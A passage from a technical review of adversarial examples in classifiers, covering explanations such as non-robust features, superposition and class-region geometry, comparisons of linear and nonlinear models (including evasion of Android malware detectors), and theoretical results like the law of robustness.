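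The network reached 63.3% accuracy when trained with randomly chosen wrong classes, against 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. However, the alterations might have added a little visible evidence for the new class, and the network could have learned from that. A second version of the experiment tests this by relabelling images according to a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. A network that learned from the visible animal would then call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned patterns that people don't notice but that also occur in ordinary photographs.

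They also built a training set from the features of an adversarially trained network. For each original image, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted it until the robust network's last hidden layer produced nearly the same activations for both. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network with good accuracy and some resistance to attack. When they repeated the procedure using the features of an ordinary network, the newly trained network had almost no resistance. This suggests that the data can make a network vulnerable even if the training method stays the same.

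Fragile features would explain why attacks carry over between networks, since different networks can learn the same features from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network. But Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful and didn't carry over to other networks. Adversarial examples can therefore exploit either real patterns in the data or the peculiarities of one model.

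### Networks with random weights

An untrained network hasn't learned any features or overfitted any data, yet small changes to its input can fool it too. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves this for ReLU networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most such networks and most inputs x with d values, a change with an l2 norm of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, reverses the sign of the output. An attacker can find this change by following the gradient.

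The proof compares the size of the output with the size of the gradient. It assumes that the input has length √d, which is 28 for a 784-pixel image, and that the weights are scaled so signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. The output is then very likely to be no larger than about √(ln d), or 2.6 for this image. Around the input, the gradient's length stays above some constant c, so moving a distance of √(ln d)/c along the gradient changes the output enough to reverse its sign. If c were 1, that distance would be 2.6, less than a tenth of the input's length.

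The hard part is showing that the gradient stays large. A ReLU blocks the gradient when it is off, and at a typical input about half of the ReLUs are off. But because each layer has many more inputs than outputs, the units that remain on can still change the next layer's values in any direction. A small change to the input switches off only a few more units. But the constant c shrinks with every added layer, so the guarantee gets weaker as the network gets deeper.

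Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step is enough to find adversarial examples for random two-layer networks. For networks with a smooth nonlinear function in place of the ReLU, their result holds for any hidden-layer width that grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) covers deeper networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cover convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image.

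These proofs support a version of the linear view. A linear boundary with random weights also lies about one unit from a typical input of length √d, and a single step succeeds because the first-order approximation is accurate enough over that distance. The proofs also show that the vulnerability need not come from the data, since Daniely and Schacham's result holds for any distribution of inputs, even one that another classifier could handle robustly.

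However, real networks have trained weights. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, scaling every image to length 28. For most of the 1,000 images they attacked, they found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. Training had not moved the boundary far from most of the images, though the theorem doesn't explain why.

### Recent accounts

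Salvatore and colleagues offer the most developed recent account, and it favours geometry over either nonlinearity or linearity alone. They look at all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and ask in how many dimensions this region extends. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then measure how the samples vary in each of their main directions. If the variances are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the effective number of dimensions is

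(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

This measure equals 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest. It was about 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, and about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the region that an ordinary network assigned to a class. Almost all the sampled images looked like noise to a person. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, had regions just as large for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

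A region that extends in nearly every direction passes relatively close to most images. In a simplified model, each dimension that the region lacks adds 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image. A region with few dimensions is about as far away as another random image, at a squared distance of around 500. For a region with all 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance is about 50. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary is consistent with this model, since in both cases the vulnerability comes from directions in which real images hardly vary.

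Salvatore and colleagues tested the account on 18 networks. The more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, although the best still had about 250. One network classified 71% of test images correctly under attack. Its regions for deer, dogs and horses had 80 to 140 dimensions, and some samples from those regions were recognisable animals.

But their sampling method makes it hard to say whether high dimension makes a network easy to fool. The search stops at the first image that the network assigns to the target class. If the network is easy to fool, the search ends close to where it began, and the sample is still mostly the original noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. The high dimension therefore partly measures how easy the network is to fool. Nobody has yet reduced the dimension directly and shown that the network becomes more robust.

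In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that superposition causes adversarial examples, and they tested this by intervening on it, though only in small models. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions overlap and the features interfere with each other. Normally only a few features are active and the interference is slight. But if 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, an attacker who raises all of them by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5. Small effects add up inside the network just as they do in a linear classifier.

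Their small models had 100 input features but only 20 hidden units. By changing how often each feature was active, they could control superposition, which is how far a model represents more features than it has units. More superposition generally made the models easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced it. In ResNet18, a real image network, they couldn't vary superposition directly and had only indirect signs that robust versions use less of it. The number of active features there depended on the attack method. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated about 126 features on average and FGSM images 128, but PGD images activated 351. PGD, which takes many steps, seems to exploit interactions between features that FGSM's single step misses.

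### What the explanations predict about complexity

If nonlinear pockets were the cause, a more complex network should be easier to fool, because it has more freedom to create them. On the linear view, adding ReLU layers should make little difference as long as the network stays nearly linear around each image, but a model that is nonlinear in the right way should be harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a network with enough hidden units, unlike a linear model, can at least represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still separates the classes.

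On the tilting account, extra capacity makes a network easier to fool when the network uses it to overfit, and suitable regularisation should prevent this. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, by contrast, expect any complex classifier that performs well on high-dimensional data to be vulnerable. On the fragile-features account, the effect of capacity seems to depend on training. Under ordinary training, a more capable model may find more fragile features and become easier to fool as its accuracy improves. Adversarial training penalises the use of these features, so the same model could use its capacity to learn sturdier ones.

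The results on random networks imply that width alone offers little protection. Salvatore and colleagues' account does not directly predict the effect of size, because under it a larger network would be safer only if its class regions had fewer dimensions.

Superposition gives the clearest reason to expect larger networks to be more robust, since features need to overlap less when there are more neurons. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) makes a similar prediction from a simplified physical model, in which large networks that store features resist attack better than small ones. But a network may use its extra neurons to represent more features instead of separating the ones it has. Gorton and Lewis see a trade-off, because superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one, and giving it up for robustness would lose some of that capacity.

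## On the same task, which kind of model is fooled by the smaller change?

When researchers train several models on the same data and attack them all, it usually takes a smaller change to fool the linear models than the nonlinear ones. But the strength of the regularisation often matters more than whether the model is linear.

The table lists the earlier comparisons on images. Some results are the average change needed to fool the model, so a larger number means the model is harder to fool. Others are error rates under attack, so a larger number means it is easier to fool. Percentages in brackets are test errors on unaltered images.

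| Comparison | What varied | Linear models | Nonlinear models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, ten digits: average change per pixel | Regularisation, hidden layers | 0.062, 0.1 and 0.14 as the penalty rose (7.4%, 9.4%, 20%) | 0.058 and 0.065 for two sigmoid networks (1.64%, 1.54%); 0.086 for an autoencoder network (1.9%) |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, ten digits: error at an l-infinity budget of 0.25 | Type of function | 99.9% for softmax | 89.4% for maxout; 55.4% for a shallow RBF network |
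| Fawzi and colleagues, 4s and 5s: average l2 change | Kernel | 0.08 (7.0%) | 0.16 to 0.32 (0.5% to 1.1%) |
| Fawzi and colleagues, aeroplanes and cars: average l2 change | Kernel | 0.04 (21.3%) | 0.03 to 0.06 (13.1% to 16%) |

### Small networks and linear classifiers

The digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues found little difference between the networks and the most lightly regularised linear classifier, but the networks were regularised much less. The network with 100 units in each hidden layer was fooled by a slightly smaller change than that linear classifier, and the network with 200 units by a slightly larger one. The penalty was a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights in a layer, divided by the number of units in that layer. This comes to 0.00001 per squared weight for the linear classifier and 0.0000001 for the 100-unit network, a hundred times less. A heavier penalty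 more than doubled the change needed to fool the linear classifier, so it might have made the networks harder to fool as well.

The linear classifier that was hardest to fool also got a fifth of ordinary test digits wrong, while both networks got fewer than 2% wrong. Anyone who needs an accurate model would have to compare the networks with the lightest linear classifier, and the difference in the size of the change needed to fool them is negligible.

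The third nonlinear model was harder to fool than the other two. Its first layer had 400 units and came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its own input. Szegedy and colleagues kept that layer fixed and trained a softmax classifier on top. The model was almost as accurate as the ordinary networks, yet fooling it took a change about 40% larger than fooling the lightest linear classifier. This advantage might come from how the layer learned its features. It can't come from depth, because the model had only one hidden layer.

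The gap of about ten percentage points that Goodfellow and colleagues found between softmax and maxout is hard to interpret. They used the fast gradient sign method, whose single step suits a linear model much better than a deep one, so a stronger attack could have raised the maxout network's error rate. The allowed change was also so large that both models failed on nearly every digit, so the test can't show which would have failed first as the change grew.

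### More flexible kernels

Fawzi and his co-authors compared a linear SVM with SVMs that use more flexible kernels. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 lets the score depend on products of two pixels, and one of degree 3 on products of three. With an RBF kernel, a smaller width lets the boundary bend more sharply. On 4s and 5s, the more flexible SVMs were harder to fool. The average change needed to fool the model was 0.08 for the linear SVM, 0.19 for degree 2 and 0.24 for degree 3. It was 0.16 for the wider RBF kernel and 0.32 for the narrower one. The flexible models were also more accurate.

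On photographs of aeroplanes and cars, the advantage almost disappeared. The degree-2 model was slightly easier to fool than the linear SVM, at 0.03 against 0.04, even though it made fewer errors on ordinary photographs. The narrow RBF model was again the hardest to fool, but its 0.06 was small compared with the average distance of 0.39 to the nearest photograph of the other class. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that none of the models had captured what distinguishes a car from an aeroplane. Overfitting may have contributed, since the models were trained on only 1,000 photographs. The narrow RBF model classified all of these correctly but got 13.1% of the test photographs wrong.

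The figures for nonlinear models may also be too high. The attack searched for the smallest change by following gradients, which can miss it in a nonlinear model. The measured distances are therefore upper limits on the smallest change, and Han and Rubinstein showed why these limits may be especially loose for narrow RBF kernels. They trained two RBF SVMs on the same two-feature data, one with a much narrower kernel than the other. Both models classified every test point correctly. The researchers then attacked the same two points in each model. Under the wider kernel, both points followed the gradient to the boundary. Under the narrower one, they either moved away from the boundary or took many more steps to reach it.

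This happens because an RBF score fades with distance from the training examples. If the kernel is narrow compared with the gap between the classes, the score is almost flat in the gap, so an attacker who moves away from one class gets no information about where the other one is. In tests on digits and spam, Han and Rubinstein found a sharp threshold at which slightly widening the kernel made the attack far more successful.

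They also proposed a remedy for tasks with more than two classes, an attack that follows the gradient of the ratio between the current class's score and another's, so it has to move towards a specific alternative. This attack could fool models that the ordinary gradient attack could not, so the narrow kernel had made the search harder without removing all the nearby adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues had a similar problem with flat scores when they attacked a neural network that detects malicious PDF files. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on such detectors, describes a combination of several SVMs that gradient attacks evaded completely.

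### The same model with more or less regularisation

The fullest comparison avoids several of these problems. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of model, each in a lightly regularised version, which they call high-complexity, and a more heavily regularised one, which they call low-complexity. The linear models were an SVM, logistic regression and a ridge classifier, which fits the labels by squared error with a penalty on the weights. The nonlinear ones included an RBF SVM and a ReLU network with two hidden layers.

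The first task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The researchers chose settings that gave all the models similar accuracy, with test errors between 1% and 3% before the attack. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each model and repeated the experiment ten times with different training and test images. To keep the attacker's search from stalling, they started it both from the original image and from a point in the direction of a randomly chosen image of the other digit.

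The second task used data from Drebin, an Android malware detector that checks an app for features such as permissions, suspicious function calls and network addresses. The attacker could add features to a malicious app but not remove any, because removing them might break the malware. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless apps. The table shows the share of digits each model got wrong at an l2 budget of 1 (about 0.036 per pixel) and the share of malicious apps it missed after the attacker added up to five features.

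| Model | Digits, light regularisation | Digits, heavier | Malware, light regularisation | Malware, heavier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96% | 19% | 98% | 27% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 60% | 84% | 57% |
| Ridge classifier | 100% | 83% | 99% | 34% |
| RBF SVM | 17% | 10% | 49% | 17% |
| Neural network | 34% | 19% | 57% | 36% |

In all five rows and on both tasks, the lightly regularised version was easier to fool. The two linear SVMs had the same inputs and almost the same accuracy on ordinary digits, but the lightly regularised one failed on 96% of the altered digits and the other on 19%.

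Demontis and colleagues also concluded that nonlinear models tend to be less vulnerable than linear ones. This is true of most pairs in the table, and the RBF SVM with heavier regularisation did best on both tasks. But the linear SVM with heavier regularisation did as well as the better neural network on digits and beat both networks on malware. When the attacker could add ten features, the linear SVM missed 56% of the malicious apps, while the two networks missed 66% and 82%.

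The ranking can even change from one input to the next. The researchers give the smallest l2 change that fooled each SVM on two example digits. For the first digit, it was 0.45 for the lightly regularised linear SVM, 0.85 and 1.1 for the two RBF SVMs, and 1.7 for the other linear SVM. For the second digit, fooling either RBF SVM took a larger change than fooling either linear one.

All these differences appear only when the budget is small. At an l2 budget of 5, every model in the table got every digit wrong. This also suggests that the search wasn't simply getting stuck on the nonlinear models, although it could still have missed some smaller changes that would have fooled them.

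### Why regularisation helps

Demontis and colleagues attribute the effect of regularisation to the size of the input gradient. As in the fast gradient sign method, a small change r to the input raises the loss by about g · r, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so a larger gradient lets an attacker raise the loss more within the same budget. In malware detection, adding one feature changes one value from 0 to 1, so the budget ε limits the sum of the absolute changes (the l1 norm). The loss can then rise by at most about ε times the largest absolute value in g.

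Suppose two models both give an image a score of 2, and the decision changes at 0. If the first model's gradient has length 1 throughout the area around the image, the attacker needs an l2 change of 2. If the second model's gradient has length 4 there, a change of 0.5 is enough. A penalty on the weights usually gives a smoother function with a smaller gradient. When the researchers gradually increased the weight decay of a neural network on the digit task, both its gradient size and its error rate under attack fell.

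They suggest this is also why such tiny changes can fool deep networks. Many inputs and light regularisation both tend to make the gradient large, so the attacker needs only a small change.

However, different kinds of model can't be ranked by gradient size. The lightly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients in the digit experiment, but the ridge classifier was easier to fool. Different training methods produce scores and losses on different scales, and a large gradient does little harm if the score is far from the threshold. Demontis and colleagues therefore compare gradients only between models trained with the same algorithm. Their account explains the differences within each row of the table, but it doesn't explain why the nonlinear models usually did better than the linear ones.

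### Attacks built on a simpler model

The attacks discussed so far assume that the attacker knows the target's parameters. In a transfer attack, which is crafted on a substitute model instead, the complexity of the substitute matters too. Papernot and colleagues observed that adversarial examples carry over between logistic regression, SVMs and neural networks but, as Demontis and colleagues point out, did not clearly explain why.

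The same approximation gives an explanation. Let g be the target's gradient and θ the angle between it and the substitute's gradient. An attacker with an l2 budget of ε who follows the substitute's gradient raises the target's loss by about

ε × ‖g‖₂ × cos θ.

When the attacker has full knowledge of the target, θ is zero and the increase is ε‖g‖₂. The cosine of θ is therefore the fraction of this increase that a transfer attack achieves. On the digit task, the cosine correlated strongly (0.91) with how close the error rate under a transfer attack came to the error rate under a full-knowledge attack.

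Attacks on the lightly regularised linear SVM worked better when they were built on a more heavily regularised SVM than on a substitute with the same design as the target. Demontis and colleagues trained the substitutes and the targets on separate sets of digits. Two lightly regularised SVMs trained this way had gradients with an average cosine of only 0.14, which means that they were almost at right angles. With the more heavily regularised SVM as the substitute, the cosine was 0.32. At an l2 budget of 2, attacks built on the lightly regularised substitute made the target misclassify 27% of the digits, while attacks built on the more heavily regularised one made it misclassify 80%.

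A lightly regularised model fits many chance patterns in its training set. An attack on it exploits those patterns, which a model trained on other digits doesn't share. Heavier regularisation leaves mostly the patterns that both training sets have in common. At this budget, attacks from the more heavily regularised linear SVM caused an average error rate of 69% across twelve targets, compared with 22% for the lightly regularised one. For neural networks, the figures were 66% and 56%.

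The results of Szegedy and colleagues partly fit this account. Of all their models, the most heavily regularised linear classifier produced the examples that transferred best to other models, and these fooled the 100-unit network on 48.1% of the digits. But they also contained the largest changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regularisation.

They also found that examples made for the 100-unit network fooled the lightest linear classifier 28.9% of the time, while examples made for that classifier fooled the network only 2% of the time. This difference is harder to explain, because the changes were about the same size on average and the cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions. One possible reason is that many digits lie very close to the linear classifier's boundary, since it misclassified 6.7% of its training digits even without an attack. The smallest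 change that fools the classifier on such a digit would be too slight to affect the network, while a change made for the network could easily push the digit across the linear boundary.

A model that is easy to attack directly can therefore be a poor basis for attacking others. This does little to protect a defender who keeps the model's parameters secret, because in these experiments substitutes trained on a fifth as much data produced attacks that worked about as well, and the attacker never had to query the target.

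### Random forests

A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data. It is strongly nonlinear, and its output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Demontis and colleagues attacked forests of 30 trees with examples made to fool other models, called substitutes. The forests misclassified 2% of unaltered digits, but 42% to 54% of altered ones, depending on the substitute, when each change was limited to an l2 norm of 1. The same attacks fooled the neural networks on at most 14% of the digits.

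With two classes, a model that gave every image the same answer would have an error rate of about 50%. The researchers examined the trees to find out how such a small change could fool them. One tree answered "8" if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and "9" if not. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which flipped the tree's answer.

Training is likely to put some thresholds very close to black or white, because it chooses them from values that occur in the training data, and a pixel may be almost always black in one class and white in the other. Ordinary images rarely contain the values in between, so the poor placement doesn't affect accuracy on them. An l2 attack changes almost every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross a threshold somewhere on every path through a tree.

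On malware, by contrast, forests were among the hardest models to fool. When an attacker could add up to 30 of 5,000 features, the forests still missed at most 15% of the malicious apps, while similar transfer attacks got up to 92% past a neural network. With so few changes, the attacker was unlikely to hit the features that mattered in enough of the trees. Each feature was also either present or absent, so there was no threshold that a tiny change could cross. An attack designed for trees might have done better on both tasks, but the contrast suggests that which model is easier to fool depends on the kind of change an attacker can make.

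### Malware detectors with evenly spread weights

How a linear model spreads weight across its features can matter as much as the total weight. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, tried to make Drebin's linear SVM harder to evade. They kept it linear because they thought a nonlinear model would be too slow to train for this purpose. An attacker who changes K features can lower the score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights, so they limited the size of each weight during training. This forces the model to rely on many features instead of a few.

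In one test of malware detectors, the attacker knew all the models' weights, and the detection thresholds were set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless apps. Changing two features cut the standard SVM's detection rate to 60%, while the evenly weighted SVM fell to that rate only after 15 changes. The evenly weighted SVM's largest weight averaged 0.5, compared with 2.5 for the standard SVM. Two changes could therefore lower the standard SVM's score by up to 5, while the evenly weighted SVM would need at least ten changes for the same drop. Without an attack, the evenly weighted SVM detected only slightly less malware than the standard one.

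The two models had the same linear form and the same 10,000 features, so they were equally complex in their number of parameters. The safer model was more complex in another sense, because it was less sparse. A sparse model, in which a few features carry most of the weight, is easier to describe and understand. Demontis and colleagues (2017) identify a trade-off between sparsity and security, because an attacker can defeat a sparse model by changing just those few features. The spam filter that relied on a few heavily weighted words had the same weakness.

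Choosing a different model doesn't help once an attacker can change enough features. In one test, researchers made malicious apps imitate harmless ones until their features were almost identical. Even a far more complex classifier could not have told them apart. The remedy in that case is to find features that are harder for an attacker to change.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Machine Learning Based Android Malware Classifiers*, Abaid, Kaafar and Jha (2019) found a larger advantage for nonlinear models. They rebuilt Drebin with four algorithms and attacked each version by removing the features that most strongly indicated malware and adding harmless ones. An attacker who didn't know the training data, the features or the algorithm lowered the linear SVM's detection rate from 100% to 12%, but lowered the neural network's only to 23% and the random forest's only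 to 78%.

Two features of the study weaken this result. First, the researchers tested the neural network only with attacks built on other models, because they reasoned that it has no simple list of feature weights to exploit. However, an attacker can calculate the network's gradient and use it to attack the network directly, as Biggio and colleagues had done for PDF files. When Demontis and colleagues did this on the Drebin data in 2019, adding five features got between a third and three fifths of the malicious apps past their networks.

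Second, the nonlinear detectors caught less malware even without an attack. On the original data, in which fewer than 5% of the apps were malicious, the random forest detected only 4% of the malware, while Abaid and colleagues' copy of the linear SVM detected 92%. The random forest's rate rose to 50% when they balanced the two classes. A detector that misses half of the malware before any attack isn't a safer choice, even if an attack barely lowers its performance.

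### Depth and width

The comparisons above are mostly between a linear model and a fairly small nonlinear one. Fawzi and colleagues also compared networks of different sizes, training convolutional networks with one, two and three hidden layers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They added each new layer on top of the previous network and kept the earlier layers fixed. For a fair comparison, they stopped training early where necessary so that all three networks had an error rate of about 35%.

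Adding a second layer made the network clearly harder to fool, but adding a third made little further difference. In a network with one hidden layer, changing the width (the number of feature maps, each of which records where one learned pattern appears in the image) barely affected the size of the smallest change that fooled it. VGG-16 and VGG-19, networks with 16 and 19 layers that classify large photographs, were both fooled, on average, by a change of about 0.3% of the image's l2 length.

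Matching the error rates removes accuracy as a confound but may introduce a difference in training. If the deeper networks reached 35% error sooner, they had less training, and robustness can keep improving after accuracy has levelled off. The networks were also poor classifiers by current standards. Even so, the results suggest that extra depth helps most when the network is very shallow, and that with ordinary training, more layers or units add little protection.

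## Does resisting attack require a more complex model?

Some tasks require a more complex model to resist attack. Researchers have proved that, on certain constructed data, simple classifiers are accurate but always easy to fool, while a more complex classifier is both accurate and robust. But ordinary training may not find that robust classifier. In other settings, extra parameters make a model easier to fool.

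### Brightness or orientation

Fawzi and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. Each image is a square grid of pixels containing one bright line, and the task is to tell vertical lines from horizontal ones. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical images and darker by a in the horizontal ones. In a four-pixel image with a vertical line on the left, the two left pixels have the value 1 + a and the two right pixels have the value a.

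A linear classifier can't detect the orientation. The average value of every pixel is 0.5 + a across the vertical images and 0.5 − a across the horizontal ones, so the averages differ only in brightness. The best linear classifier adds up the four pixels, halves the total and subtracts 1. The result is 2a for every vertical image and −2a for every horizontal one, so it makes no errors. But an l2 change of length 2a reverses the classification, and no other accurate linear classifier can withstand a larger change. If a is 0.05, an attacker can fool the classifier on a vertical image by darkening each pixel by 0.05, a change of length 0.1.

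A quadratic classifier can multiply pairs of pixels. Let x₁ and x₂ be the top and bottom pixels on the left, and x₃ and x₄ those on the right. Fawzi and colleagues use the score

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄,

which equals (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃). Each bracket compares two diagonally opposite pixels, so the difference in brightness cancels out. Both brackets have size 1, with the same sign for a vertical line and opposite signs for a horizontal one. To change the answer, an attacker has to bring one bracket to zero. The shortest way is to move two opposite pixels towards each other by 0.5 each, a change of length 1/√2, or about 0.71, whatever the value of a. Apart from the faint brightness offset, the altered image is then exactly halfway between a vertical and a horizontal line, so a person couldn't name its orientation either.

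Fawzi and colleagues conclude that classifiers are vulnerable when they are not flexible enough for the task. They also prove an upper limit on the robustness of quadratic classifiers. The limit depends on how much the average products of pixel pairs differ between the classes, and in this example that difference stays large even as *a* shrinks to zero. However, flexibility makes robustness possible without guaranteeing it. Both classifiers are perfect on unaltered images, so training for accuracy alone does not favor orientation over brightness.

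### Tasks on which every simple classifier is fragile

In the line example, a slightly more complex classifier is enough to resist attack. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) asked how much more complex a robust classifier might need to be than an accurate one.

Nakkiran's first construction has a label y of 1 or −1 and n input values, each of which independently has a 51% chance of equaling y and a 49% chance of equaling −y. A single value barely helps predict y, but the sign of the sum is reliable when n is large. With 100,000 values, the sum averages about 2,000 in the direction of the correct label and typically varies by about 316, so its sign is almost never wrong. An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier fails on a substantial share of inputs under this attack, however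 large n is. A classifier that first rounds each value to 1 or −1 undoes the attack, because a change of 0.5 can't push a value past zero.

Linear classifiers also face a trade-off between accuracy and robustness here. One that uses a single value is right 51% of the time, with or without the attack. One that adds up three values is right 51.5% of the time without the attack. Under attack, it is right only when all three values match the label, which happens 13% of the time. In this example the trade-off exists only among linear classifiers, and rounding avoids it, although other researchers had argued that such trade-offs are inherent in the task.

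Rounding is a small addition, and it works only because the data are binary. In Nakkiran's second construction, a robust classifier has to be vastly more complex than an accurate one. The input contains a random string of n bits, z, and the label is g(z), where g assigns each string 0 or 1 with no exploitable pattern. The input also contains a faint hint, equal to ε times the label. A classifier that uses the hint is always right when there is no attack. An attacker who can change the input by up to ε can erase the hint, so the classifier must compute g(z) from the bits. If g assigns its values at random, this essentially requires a table with an entry for every string, or about 10³⁰ entries for 100 bits. Nakkiran proved that for a suitable g, no classifier that runs in less than exponential time can do noticeably better than guessing under attack.

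Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature and suggests that a more realistic one might be hard only for networks of a certain size. The constructions therefore show that robustness can require complexity, but they don't show that classifying photographs robustly requires it. People seem to classify photographs robustly, and Nakkiran takes this as a reason to think that a robust classifier exists and that current models may be too simple to represent it.

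### Discarding weak signals

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) shows how a ReLU can provide robustness on data somewhat more like images. Each input combines a few features, about k, from a large dictionary of d features. Each feature present has a strength of at least 1/√k. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the features, with weights of similar size.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, and each input contains 25 of them with strengths of 0.2 or −0.2. If all the weights are 1 or −1, the score is typically about 1 in size. An attacker can cancel a score of 1 by changing every feature by 0.0001 in the right direction, a change with an l2 length of only 0.01.

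Now suppose the classifier ignores any feature weaker than 0.1. The attacker's changes to the 9,975 absent features no longer have any effect. Cancelling the score by altering the 25 features that are present means changing each of them by 0.04, for a length of 0.2. In general, a linear classifier gives way to changes of about 1/√d, while one with a threshold withstands changes of nearly 1/√k. A pair of ReLUs can provide the threshold. If s is the strength of a feature and b is the threshold, then

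max(0, s − b) − max(0, −s − b)

is zero whenever s lies between −b and b.

Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that some models are too simple to do this. Under a small l-infinity attack, linear classifiers do little better than a coin toss, even when one could separate the unaltered data perfectly. The same is true of polynomials of any fixed degree, including quadratics, which were complex enough for the four-pixel images. It is also true of neural tangent kernels, which approximate a network whose hidden features stay at their random starting values.

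### More data or a better-suited model

A model can also be fragile because it has learned from too few examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes whose average inputs are opposite patterns, θ and −θ. Each of the d values in θ is about 1 in size, and each input adds random noise with a standard deviation of up to about d^(1/4). A single labelled example is enough to train a linear classifier with 99% accuracy, using the example multiplied by its label as the weights.

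This works because the noise mostly cancels when the classifier adds up many values, while the correct pattern contributes about d to the score. But an attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Noise increases the size of each weight to about d^(1/4), so the shift is about ε × d^(5/4), which exceeds d unless ε is smaller than about d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so making the classifier robust takes about ε²√d examples.

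Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in this setting, no learning method can succeed with many fewer examples than this, however complex its model. For a fixed budget, the number needed grows roughly as √d, which is 28 for a 784-pixel image and 388 for a colour photograph with 150,528 values.

In the paper's second setting, a more complex model can become robust with fewer examples. Each input value is 1 or −1 and matches the pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough to train an accurate linear classifier, but a robust linear classifier needs more examples as the number of input values grows. If the model first replaces each value with its sign, one example is enough to make it robust to any l-infinity change smaller than 1. This added step suits the data because the original values are all 1 or −1, so a change that small can't flip their signs.

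The pixels of handwritten digits are mostly black or white, and adding a thresholding layer to a digit network reduced the number of images it needed for robustness. Colour photographs don't allow this shortcut. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 that had enough capacity to fit its training images even under attack, but this resistance didn't fully carry over to new images. The network classified 87% of new images correctly without an attack but only 47% with one.

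### The law of robustness

A model with about n parameters can often fit n data points, much as n equations determine n unknowns. In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that fitting them smoothly can take about d times as many parameters, where d is the number of values in each input. They called this a universal law of robustness.

The law concerns a model that predicts a number from noisy data. Let σ² be the average squared noise in the labels, and suppose that the model's mean squared error on its n training examples is at least η below σ². Such a model must have fitted some of the noise. If it belongs to a family with p parameters, its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

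L ≥ C × η × √(nd/p),

where C is a constant and the result leaves out a logarithmic factor. To keep L at a fixed level as n and d grow, p has to grow roughly as nd.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of distributions such as a high-dimensional bell curve or points spread evenly over a sphere. If the inputs have a length of about 1, a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely differs from its average by much more than L/√d. A smooth function is therefore nearly constant on typical inputs, so it fits random noise poorly. The probability that any one function fits the noise closely enough is at most about e^(−nη²d/L²), ignoring constants. A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so p has to be about nη²d/L² before one of them is likely to fit the noise that closely, and solving for L gives the law.

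The standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits has 784 pixels per image, so nd is about 47 million. √(nd/p) is then about 23 for the network with 89,400 weights described earlier, and 1 for a network with 47 million parameters. A score with a Lipschitz constant of 23 could change from −1 to 1 over a distance of 0.09, while one with a constant of 1 would need a distance of at least 2.

But these figures leave out C and η. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the law with every constant stated, including a C of 1/512. This makes the guaranteed minimum for the small digit network less than 0.05, too low to rule out any useful model. Peter didn't try to optimise the constant, so the true minimum may be much higher. As it stands, the law describes how the required number of parameters grows, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether a particular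 network is large enough.

### How far the law extends

The factor of d depends on isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped this assumption and obtained a lower limit proportional to √(n/p) for any data within a bounded region. Under that limit, about n parameters could be enough. They also derived a limit that doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but it grows only as n^(1/d). For the digits, that is 60,000^(1/784), or about 1.01, so it barely constrains a model of high-dimensional images.

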